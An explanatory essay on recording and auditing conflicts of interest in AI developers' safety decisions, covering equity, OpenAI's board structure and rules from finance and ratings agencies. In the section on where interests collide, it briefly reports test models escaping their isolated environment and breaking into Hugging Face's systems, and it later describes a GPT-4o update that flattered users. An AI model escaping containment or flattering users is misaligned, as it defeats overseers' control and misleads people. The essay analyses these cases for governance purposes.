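# Recording and auditing conflicts of interest in AI developers' safety decisions

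## What a conflict of interest is in a decision about AI safety

A conflict of interest exists when a person or organisation with a duty to judge something also has an interest that could sway the judgement. The companies that build the most capable AI models are in this position when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They test the model, weigh the results and choose the launch date, but they also earn revenue from the model, and many of their staff own shares. AI developers could handle these conflicts as medicine, finance and several branches of engineering do, by identifying each conflict, recording it, keeping the record and letting somebody review the decision afterwards.

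In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a test team has spent a month checking whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most results look fine, but in one set the model's answers improve sharply when the testers change how they ask the questions. The testers don't yet know how much further the answers could improve, so they ask for three more weeks. The company has already told its customers the launch date, and everyone in the meeting to decide on the launch, including the head of testing, owns shares in the company. After an hour, they agree to launch on schedule and continue testing afterwards. Nobody has lied or hidden a result, and the decision may even be right.

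Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on AI developers, call this position a structural conflict of interest. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or to sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) also attributes the problem to incentives rather than incompetence, arguing that competitive pressure leads companies to design tests to confirm that a model is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible. These arguments give reason to expect such pressure, but they cannot establish what happened in a particular meeting. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the remedy they recommend.

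### Duty, interest and judgement

In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to protect, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include income, promotion and recognition. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in the decision.

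In the launch meeting, the duty is to say honestly whether the evidence shows the model to be safe enough. The competing interest is the shares. The judgement is whether a month of testing was enough, which no measurement can settle. A conflict of interest requires all three. A cook in the company canteen may own shares, but he has no duty to assess the model. An outside tester who earns the same fee whatever she finds, and who expects no further work from the company, has the duty but no competing interest. If the company had fixed a pass mark long before and a machine did the scoring, there would be little judgement left for the shares to influence.

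The committee observed that the more closely researchers follow standard methods, the less room there is for improper influence. AI testing is some way from having such standard methods and still relies heavily on judgement, which leaves more room for an interest to affect the result. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, whether a model has crossed a threshold is a holistic judgement based on all the evidence.

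### Bias, misconduct and honest trade-offs

A conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone. If it does, the result is bias. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes unintentional bias as potentially a worse threat in research than deliberate misconduct, because people with the bias cannot see how their own behaviour has changed. Someone in the launch meeting who says "the shares made no difference to me" may be sincere, but that is weak evidence that the shares had no influence.

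Policies on conflicts of interest deal with the circumstances of a decision, which anyone can check beforehand. The National Academies committee considered looking at motives or results instead, and rejected both. Outsiders can hardly ever establish a motive, because a professional judgement consists of many small choices, each with several reasons behind it, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Results are no better a guide. Those competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on either side. If the model launches on schedule and nothing bad follows, the team may have judged well or may have been lucky.

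The committee also objected to the common contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because it suggests that a conflict becomes actual only once somebody has given way to it. A tester who deletes worrying results to protect her shares has committed misconduct, which calls for an investigation and a penalty, whereas a conflict calls for prevention. Keeping the two separate also encourages disclosure. People take offence at hearing that they have a conflict of interest, as if it were an accusation, and they will declare their interests more readily once they accept that the term describes their position rather than their character.

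An ordinary trade-off is harder to distinguish from a conflict of interest. A three-week delay has drawbacks that have nothing to do with shares, because it holds up people who would benefit from the model and engineers who would use it to find flaws in their own systems. Someone with no stake would still have to weigh those drawbacks against the risk, and might find it difficult. The committee calls a clash between two duties a conflict of obligation, and its example is a doctor who must choose between keeping a contagious patient's confidentiality and protecting a person that patient could harm. A rough test is to imagine the decision being made by someone with the same knowledge and no stake, and to treat any difficulty that person would still have as a trade-off.

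The test is hard to apply because the argument for a decision and the developer's interest often favor the same choice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A disinterested reader might well accept this argument. But its conclusion also lets the company keep earning money, and readers cannot tell from the argument alone which consideration mattered more.

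### Individual and institutional, financial and otherwise

An institution, such as a university hospital or an AI developer, can itself have a conflict of interest. The committee's companion chapter, the National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, covers cases where an institution's own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, put its main duties at risk. Its leading example is the death of Jesse Gelsinger in 1999 in a gene-transfer trial at a University of Pennsylvania institute. The university and several past and present officials had financial interests in the company that developed the treatment. The company contributed $25 million to the institute's annual budget. The institute's director, who was also the lead researcher, had founded the company and kept a stake in it. The trial therefore involved both an individual conflict, from the director's stake,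 and an institutional one, from the university's.

Recusal, which means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict, deals with an individual's stake by letting someone else decide, but no employee can stand in for the company. Even if everyone in the launch meeting had sold their shares that morning, the company would still need the revenue and its investors would still be waiting for a return. The comparison with medicine is weaker here, because a university can give up its stake in a treatment and remain a university, whereas a commercial AI developer that never released a model would have no business. The developer can manage its institutional conflict, or bring in outsiders who do not share it, but it cannot get rid of it.

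Conflict-of-interest policies usually cover money. The National Academies committee explained that financial interests are not necessarily more corrupting than others, but are more objective and easier to count. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) gives a longer list for people who build AI, which includes career, reputation, prestige, funding and future opportunities as well as stock options. Loyalty to colleagues also belongs on the list, because a tester who asks for three weeks for testing may spoil the launch for colleagues who have worked nights on it.

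Belief in the company's mission is hard to classify. The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry *Conflict of interest* counts an ideological interest as a secondary interest like any other. An assessor who is convinced that the world will be safer if her employer stays ahead has a reason to favour release even if she owns no shares in the company. Similarly, an assessor who has publicly predicted disaster has a reputational interest in finding evidence of it. But if all convictions counted, hardly any competent person would be free of a conflict, and a company that listed its employees' beliefs would be running something close to a loyalty test. A sensible rule is to count facts that others can check, such as a published forecast or a promotion that depends on the launch, and to exclude opinions.

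Even so, saying that everyone at the company has a conflict of interest does not help decide whom to exclude from the launch meeting. *AI Risk Skepticism* calls the developers' conflict "unquestionable", which may be true, but conflicts differ in severity. The committee grades them by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could result. The likelihood depends on the value of the interest (relative to what such professionals usually earn), how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on what the duty protects, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone else reviews it. The conflicts in the launch meeting are severe by nearly all of these measures. Review by colleagues would normally help, but the committee adds that reviewers must have no conflicts of their own, and everyone in that meeting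 holds the same shares.

### The path of a safety decision

Most decisions to release a model start from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. A risk threshold is a level of capability or danger at which the framework calls for stronger protections or a halt. One of OpenAI's is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Developers usually publish a system card with the model, describing its tests, their results and the safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests AI models, found twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and all twelve said they intended to have some form of oversight.

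Between the framework and the card, the decision usually passes through four groups. Internal assessors, who are employees, test the model and report the results. An advisory group of senior staff turns the results into a recommendation, executives accept or reject it, and the board oversees the process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, which OpenAI (2026) in May still called the foundation of its approach, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's recommendations range from approving a launch to asking for further evaluation, so a request for three more weeks would be normal. The board can also have a larger role. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes special cases in which Anthropic's board and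 a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both give approval.

Assessors exercise discretion through many small choices that nobody else sees, such as which questions to put to the model, how hard to push it and when to stop. The National Academies committee noticed the same thing about the lead researcher in a clinical trial, who decides which patients may enter, what counts as an outcome and which statistics to use. Executives make fewer but much larger choices. They also influence the assessors' pay and promotion, so an assessor who owns no shares can still have a conflict of interest.

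The board knows mainly what others report to it. Suppose the test team had guessed that the executives would refuse three weeks, and had asked for one instead. The conflict of interest would have influenced the request before anyone wrote anything down. The executives would have agreed at once, so there would have been no override (a decision that departs from the internal assessors' recommendation), and the process would have looked exemplary to the board.

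### The register and the record

Two documents can record different aspects of a conflict of interest. A conflict register is a maintained list of standing conflicts, stating who or what each one affects and how the organisation handles it. A decision record is a dated account of one safety decision, covering the evidence, the advice, the interests involved, any dissent, and who decided.

The declaration in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper published under RAND's rules on conflicts, shows what the body of a register entry can look like. It names three authors who work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and states that two of them founded the company and hold equity in it. It also lists the paper's recommendations that could enlarge Irregular's market, which many declarations omit. The declaration thus identifies the person, the interest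 and the judgement it bears on. A register would add how the organisation handles the conflict. At the University of Pittsburgh, for example, a standing committee reviews certain transactions for institutional conflicts and recommends a management plan, which senior officials then approve.

The closest thing to a decision record in OpenAI's published procedures is a written justification. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company commits to documenting why it finds a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A full decision record would also list the names, stakes and objections of the people who took part. In the invented case, the two documents might read as follows.

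| | Conflict register | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | One standing conflict | One decision |
| Sample entry | Head of testing: holds shares; reports to an executive whose bonus depends on launches; a second assessor repeats part of her tests | 3 March: testers asked for three weeks because one set of results was still rising; executives chose to launch on 10 March; one tester objected in writing; all present held shares |
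| Changes when | Someone joins, leaves, buys, sells or moves to another post | Only by dated additions |
| Leaves open | Whether the interest touched any decision | Whether the same people had the same stake in earlier decisions |

An auditor who has only the register can see that several hundred employees own shares, but not which decisions this affected. If she has only the decision records, she can see that executives overruled the testers in March, but must rely on those executives to have declared what they stood to gain. With both, she can check each declaration against the register and count how often overrides favoured release when the people deciding had most at stake. If it emerges next year that the head of testing had a private promise of a bonus for punctual launches, the auditor can get the dates of the promise from the corrected register and use the decision records to find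 the judgements from that period that should be re-examined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have governance records and interviews with staff. The interviews would be needed to find cases like that of the team that asked for one week because it expected a refusal.

If everyone at a company owns shares, the auditor cannot compare decisions by people who have a stake with decisions by people who don't. She can still compare decisions by people with large and small holdings, or a launch in the week before a share sale with a launch when no sale is near.

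## Where commercial and safety interests collide inside an AI developer

An auditor can compare people with large and small stakes only after somebody has worked out who has a stake in what. A company can do this in six steps:

1. List its safety decisions.
2. List everyone who can influence each decision.
3. List what those people stand to gain or lose.
4. Ask whether one outcome would benefit them at the expense of their duty.
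5. Estimate how much it would benefit them.
6. Choose whether to remove the conflict, manage it or disclose it.

The list of decisions should go well beyond launches. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, lists the decisions that led up to the break-in. Employees had to choose how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial repair. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the models crashed a server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing on July 7. No public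 evidence shows that money influenced these choices, but they belong on the list because stopping a test delays work.

Some people who influence safety decisions never attend a launch meeting. A sales director who promises customers a release date limits the time for testing before it begins, and a manager may give testers too little computing power to finish. The interests of people with this influence may include shares, bonuses, promotion, outside posts and forecasts they have published.

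The fourth step shortens the list, because many interests favor neither outcome. Financial regulators similarly require firms to ask whether they could profit at a client's expense. In the launch meeting example, a delay would not change the value of a tester's government bonds but might change the value of her shares in the company.

Finally, the company must choose between stronger and weaker remedies. It could remove the head of testing's conflict by paying her in cash instead of shares, or by giving the final assessment to someone without shares. It could manage the conflict by having a second assessor repeat some of her tests. If it only disclosed her shares, readers of her report could take them into account, but she would still have the same reason to favour the launch.

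### What a delay costs the person who asks for it

Suppose the head of testing holds $2 million of shares and expects a three-week delay to cut their value by 5%. Her stake in the decision is

$2,000,000 × 0.05 = $100,000.

The figure measures the difference between the two outcomes, so even a large holding creates no stake if neither outcome would affect its value. If her salary is $300,000, asking for three more weeks costs her the equivalent of four months' pay. An executive with $200 million of shares would lose $10 million.

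Nobody can know in advance that the shares will fall by 5%. That figure may be an average, reflecting a one-in-ten chance that investors abandon a funding round and the shares lose half their value. The fall may also be brief, which would hurt only people who plan to sell soon, so a register should record when each person can sell. A rough figure is enough to choose a remedy. Disclosure may suffice for a $1,000 stake, but a $10 million stake is a good reason to let someone else decide.

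Shares also give their owner some reason to be careful. If launching now carried a one-in-fifty chance of an accident that halved the company's value, the expected loss would be 1% of her holding, or $20,000, and her net interest in launching would fall to $80,000. But the share price reflects only harm that costs the company money, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company. Equity is therefore a weaker safeguard against a catastrophe than against a failure that mainly hurts the company.

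An institution's financial exposure can be calculated the same way. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity that controls the company held 26% of it in October 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion. A 5% fall in the stake's value would have cost the charity about $6.5 billion.

### Dates, share sales and rivals

A bonus for launching by March 31 can distort judgement more sharply than shares do. The value of shares might fall slightly with each week of delay, but the whole bonus is lost if the launch slips to April 1. A tester who finds something odd on March 29 could therefore lose her bonus by taking the time she needs to investigate it.

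Fundraising has a similar effect on the whole company. In July 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027. Investors might ordinarily forget a three-week delay within a year, but in the weeks before a listing the same delay could lower the price at which the company sells its shares, and the company could not recover that money later.

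Some safety frameworks also tie a developer's precautions to what its rivals do. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

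Even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone could backfire, each such clause creates another safety decision. The company has to judge whether a rival has released a comparable model and how good its safeguards are, and the rival has most of the evidence. If the people making that judgement will be free to launch once they decide the clause applies, they have a conflict of interest. The company could manage this by consulting outsiders, or at least by recording what it knew about the rival at the time.

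The Future of Life Institute also recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The Institute's grades are the opinions of seven reviewers, one of whom is the president of Encode. Two of the five people who signed the Not For Private Gain review also work for Encode, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

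Even an employee with no shares or bonus has an interest in keeping their job. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that conduct considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for sacking. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, however, the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

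Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals matter for identifying conflicts, because the remaining testers will act on what they believe could happen to them. Testers who are unsure what could get them dismissed have a reason to keep quiet.

### Whether safety staff should hold equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, started a public argument about equity when he announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its AI model, Claude. He had raised the conflict of interest himself. A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares when his own work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

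Critics of letting safety staff own shares in the developer argue that even honest staff can find respectable reasons to do what pays when the risks are uncertain. They expect such uncertainty to be common, because the danger will rarely be obvious in a particular case and it will seldom be clear whether a given step would help. Paying staff in cash, or having them sell their shares promptly, would remove this temptation. It would also help outsiders, who can check whether an assessor owns shares but not how much the shares influence her.

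Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He added that bias is only part of it, since a shareholder who sees the facts clearly may still prefer what is good for shareholders to what is good for the world. Even so, he planned to take the equity for the time being and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. His reasons for taking it included the money he could give away, his family, and the freedom to choose or fund his own work later.

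One Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly affected him. He said he had argued inside the company for commercially costly measures without ever thinking about his equity, and he believed that his friends, his colleagues and even his city influenced his views far more. Others pointed out that people often fail to notice what sways them. He may well be right about friends and colleagues, but a company can change how it pays an assessor much more easily than it can change her social life.

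The same employee had pledged half his equity to charity, and argued that his own shares added little to his incentives because many colleagues' shares would fund similar causes. A pledge reduces the donor's personal gain, but the donor still hopes the shares will rise. According to him, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity. Suppose the head of testing pledged $1 million of her $2 million in shares, and her employer matched it three to one in shares. A 5% fall in the share price would cost her $50,000 personally and her charities $200,000. If she cares about the charities as much as about herself, her stake in avoiding that fall is $250,000, compared with $100,000 without the pledge.

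The objections to a separate rule for safety staff are more practical. If a company withheld shares from them, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and researchers interested in both kinds of work would have a reason to choose capabilities. Cash of equal value would close the gap at the time of the offer, but the gap would reopen if the shares then tripled in value. Separate pay might also lower safety staff's standing in the company, because someone who asks colleagues to accept a delay is more persuasive if she would lose as much money from it as they would.

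Selling the shares would greatly reduce a person's financial stake in the AI industry but not end it, because ordinary investment funds hold AI companies too. If a delay at one developer lowered the value of a $500,000 fund by 0.01%, the owner would lose $50. The head of testing would lose $100,000 on her shares, and she has far more influence over the decision to delay than over the rest of the market.

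These objections are weak against a narrow rule. A company could pay cash to the few people who certify test results or decide when testing ends, and compensate them generously for the shares they give up. This would hardly hurt recruitment, because the rule would cover so few jobs. Carlsmith's job is a harder case, since a model's character matters for safety but he would not be deciding launch dates. The rule would also leave out the executives, who usually own the most shares and make the final decisions.

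### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which reorganised its ownership and control. The original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders). The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the Group at the time, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%.

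The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had each reviewed the plan. California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's issued a Statement of No Objection on similar conditions, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). Under both, the Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity.

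Requiring directors to ignore shareholders and consider only the mission is a strong rule, since company directors do not normally have to do this. But the rule governs directors' motives, which outsiders can rarely establish, and does not change their interests. The mission also leaves room for commercial arguments. OpenAI says that under its structure the mission and commercial success "advance together". A director who believes this can vote for an early launch because revenue will pay for safety research, and sincerely claim to have considered only the mission.

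The rule's scope is also unclear. When the terms came out, Not For Private Gain noted that "safety and security issues" included everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decided. It complained that by September 2026 OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interpreted the phrase. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, takes a broad view. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), he included a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health as well as catastrophic risks.

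The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract also required OpenAI to give the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security. The first version of the committee was much weaker. OpenAI (2024) set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its four original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI replaced it with a committee that could delay launches. Kolter became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

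D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the Group's board, while Kolter attends only as an observer. Those three must therefore judge releases for the Foundation while sharing responsibility for a business that depends on those releases. The California memorandum requires directors with both roles to take annual training on their duties, but the Group's own chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who is independent.

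The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano would join the committee and that he, too, would only observe the Group's board. Delaware and California had both required that, by late October, a second director serve only the Foundation. Christiano meets Delaware's condition as worded in the press release. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" director, which, read strictly, might not include a newcomer.

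Christiano's entry in a conflict register would be unusually varied. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also founded a research organisation in the same field and advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. In that role he will take no part in anything related to OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This protects the government's judgement but prevents the centre from using his expertise in evaluations.

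He has also published a forecast. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The forecast gives him a reputational interest in finding danger, the opposite of a shareholder's interest. Neither he nor the Foundation mentioned pay or equity when announcing the appointment, and a register would need to include those too.

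Two other appointments show why the procedure needs its fourth step. In July 2026 David Vélez, the head of Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of BNY, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain objects that their banks are significant customers of OpenAI. A bank may want a new model early, but it also has a lot to lose from an unsafe one. The register should therefore record what each bank buys and on what terms. If a contract gave a bank early access or a discount that depended on launches, the conflict would be much clearer.

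Evidence on whether the committee restrains the company is limited. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that it had caused further delays by asking for more information and had met no resistance.

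His testimony answers the broadest version of Weissman's charge, but nobody has published when the two delays happened, how long they lasted or why. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the committee obtained three weeks to finish an important test or waited two days for paperwork. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the company. If it has none, its part-time directors depend on the company for most of what they know.

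### Disputed decisions

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts may be accurate, because a team can complete every planned test and still have no time to investigate an unexpected result.

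In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it within days. The company later admitted that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had launched the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. Critics blamed a habit of training models to please people. A commercial interest could enter this decision without anyone thinking about shares, because OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence for launching and also needed that approval to sell its product.

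In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access, from stealing the model. Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic had listed the change in its policy's public revision history. A company can have an honest reason to correct a standard late, since it may discover that a rule is impractical only when it first tries to apply it, but by then it also knows which model the old rule would delay.

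OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to an update due before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity before making the update, and argues that the company was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards, revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Slowing down suggests that it took the problem seriously, but it was still writing the rules when it already had a model they would apply to. A company that changes a rule in this situation should record which models the old rule would have delayed, and what the people who approved the change stood to gain from releasing those models.

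## Conflict registers in finance, medical research and certification

Other industries already require people to record what they stand to gain from a judgement. Their rules differ in how much detail they require and who may read it, and most produce only part of a conflict register. An AI developer could combine these parts into a fuller register.

### UK investment firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks, brokers, fund managers and other financial firms in the UK. Its conflict-of-interest rules apply to almost all the firms it authorises, according to the FCA's *Client categorisation and conflicts of interest* (2025). The main rules are in one chapter of its rulebook, the FCA Handbook's *SYSC 10.1 Application*. A firm looking for conflicts must consider at least whether the firm itself, or someone connected with it:

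- could make money, or avoid a loss, at a client's expense
- has an interest in the outcome of a service that differs from the client's
- has an incentive to favour another client
- is in the same business as the client
- receives a benefit from somebody else in connection with the service.

A benefit to the firm creates a conflict only if a client also stands to lose. A fund manager who owns shares in a chain of bakeries has a conflict when she considers buying shares in the chain for a client, but not when she buys government bonds for the client. The firm must also look for conflicts that its own pay and incentives create. A similar rule for AI developers would cover a bonus for launching a model on time.

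The firm must then keep and regularly update a record of the kinds of service or activity in which a conflict has put clients at risk of damage, or may do so. Senior managers must receive written reports on these activities at least once a year. The rule does not require the record to include names, amounts or dates.

The record covers kinds of activity, so it need not mention any single decision. A bank could enter "research on companies whose shares we also sell" once and leave the entry unchanged while its analysts published 500 recommendations. A manager reading it would know why to be wary of the research, but not which recommendations to check. The rules on share issues come closer to recording individual cases. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), on which the UK rules are based, requires a firm to have a central process for identifying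 every share issue it handles and to record when it first heard of each one.

A firm also needs a written policy for managing its conflicts. Where appropriate, the policy must give separate supervisors to people whose clients have opposing interests, and remove any direct link between one group's pay and the revenue of another group whose work conflicts with theirs. An AI developer with this rule could not tie a tester's bonus to the sales team's revenue. It is less clear whether the rule would cover her shares in the company, which link her wealth to that revenue only indirectly, through the company's value.

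The rules for investment analysts are stricter. Under the Commission's regulation, analysts may not trade against their own current recommendations, except in exceptional circumstances and with approval. Anyone else may review a draft that contains a recommendation only to check that it complies with the law, not to check its facts. An AI developer could similarly keep the launch team from seeing a draft assessment until the testers had settled on their recommendation. The team might then spot a factual error too late, but it could not argue for a weaker recommendation before anyone else had read the original.

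Disclosure to clients is a last resort. If a firm cannot be reasonably confident that its arrangements will prevent damage to a client, it must tell the client this before doing business. It must describe the specific conflict, the risks and the steps it has taken, in enough detail for the client to make an informed decision. Firms must review their policies every year, and relying too heavily on disclosure counts as a deficiency.

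### What became of the FCA's consultation

The FCA moved the Commission's requirements into its own rulebook in October 2025 without changing policy, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA finalises rules on the MiFID Organisational Regulation*. That December it opened a consultation, CP25/36, on simplifying them. The FCA proposed merging near-duplicate rules without changing any firm's core obligations, and adding a provision to make the requirements proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of a firm's business. Some respondents to its earlier discussion paper had complained that the rules were unclear about when a firm may manage a conflict instead of preventing it.

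Travers Smith's *Consummate Professionals* (2026) reports that the FCA published the final rules as PS26/23 on November 20, 2026, and that they took effect on December 1. According to Macfarlanes' *Don't Call It An "Opt-up"* (2026), the FCA does not intend the changes to alter what it expects of firms in practice, and firms can wait until their next scheduled review to update their policies. The draft's most important proposal may have been to require every firm to organise itself to minimise the risk that conflicts would harm clients, a duty that had previously applied only to managers of certain retail funds. A&O Shearman's *FCA initiatives for retail, wealth and private banking* suggested that this might concern groups that combine several businesses.

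The other half of the consultation dealt with firms' individual judgements about whether a customer counts as a professional investor, who has less legal protection than an ordinary one. Some firms can deal only with professionals, so they gain a customer by deciding that somebody qualifies. The FCA proposed that firms record the information they obtained, anything they did to verify it, and their reasons for the decision. The final rules also require firms to reassess existing customers who are treated as professionals at their own request, if the firms still serve them. Regulators can therefore require firms to record their reasons for each decision that a conflict might affect, although SYSC 10.1 does not require this for conflicts in general.

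### How firms fall short

In October 2026 the FCA published a review of private markets, where investors buy companies, loans and property that are not traded on public exchanges. The FCA (2026) found that firms varied in how well they identified and managed conflicts. It sent a questionnaire to a broad sample of firms and then visited a smaller group, according to Akin's regulatory round-up *September 2026* (2026). The firms with the greatest inherent risk of conflicts were not always the best at managing them. Some had grown more complicated without strengthening their controls to match.

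Overly general entries can make a register useless. Proskauer's *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) explains that firms should record their actual conflicts promptly, with the steps they took to assess and manage each one, instead of listing conflicts common to the whole industry. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it entered only "employees hold equity".

Some firms also defined their conflicts too narrowly. They described their UK staff as advisers because colleagues abroad formally made the investment decisions, and recorded mainly the staff's personal conflicts. According to Macfarlanes' *FCA Multi-firm Review (Conflict Of Interest In Private Markets)* (2026), the FCA objected that the UK staff were often involved in significant parts of the investment process. An AI developer could use the same excuse, since its testers and safety advisers usually only make recommendations. A register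 that covered only the executives who approve launches would omit the people who decide how hard to test the model.

Firms can come to rely on disclosure instead of better controls. A private fund sometimes sells a company it owns to a new fund run by the same manager, who then has duties to both buyer and seller. According to Travers Smith's *Divided Loyalties?* (2026), the FCA noted that some managers may rely too much on disclosure or investors' consent in such sales. The FCA suggested independent challenge and stricter oversight of the valuation.

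The FCA also expects firms to have minutes and audit trails showing that they dealt with conflicts fairly. A British firm whose record lists only kinds of activity may therefore satisfy the wording of the recording rule but fall short of the FCA's expectations.

### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17g-5 bans some of the resulting conflicts of interest and allows others under certain conditions.

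A credit rating agency may accept payment from the company whose debt it rates, sell that company other services, or sell subscriptions to investors who would gain or lose from a rating. In each case, it must disclose the type of conflict on a public registration form, and maintain and enforce written procedures for managing it. Investors can learn from the form that borrowers pay the agency, but not how much a particular borrower paid for a particular rating.

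The bans mostly concern individuals. An agency may not issue a rating if the analyst, or the person who approves the rating, directly owns securities of the rated company or serves as one of its directors. Analysts may not negotiate fees or take part in sales. They may not accept gifts from the companies they rate, except minor items worth no more than $25 in total at ordinary business meetings. An agency may not rate a company's debt after advising the company on how to structure it.

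The rule also limits an agency's dependence on any one client. An agency may not issue a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. But an agency with 20 clients, each providing 5%, would pass this test even if all 20 wanted generous ratings. It could withstand losing one client, but a reputation for strictness could drive away many more. The rule manages this wider dependence through disclosure and procedures, because a ban would require someone else to pay for ratings.

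AI developers can copy the rules for individuals more easily than the 10% limit on revenue from one source. That limit makes sense only for outside testers, because an internal assessor gets her whole salary from the developer. A company could pay the people who certify its test results in cash and forbid them to own its shares or help set launch dates. American rating agencies must also re-examine certain ratings after an analyst leaves to work for a company she rated, which requires a record of who worked on each rating.

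### Medical research

American medicine has three separate disclosure systems. Researchers report their interests to their universities, drug companies report researchers' interests to the regulator, and companies report their payments to a public database.

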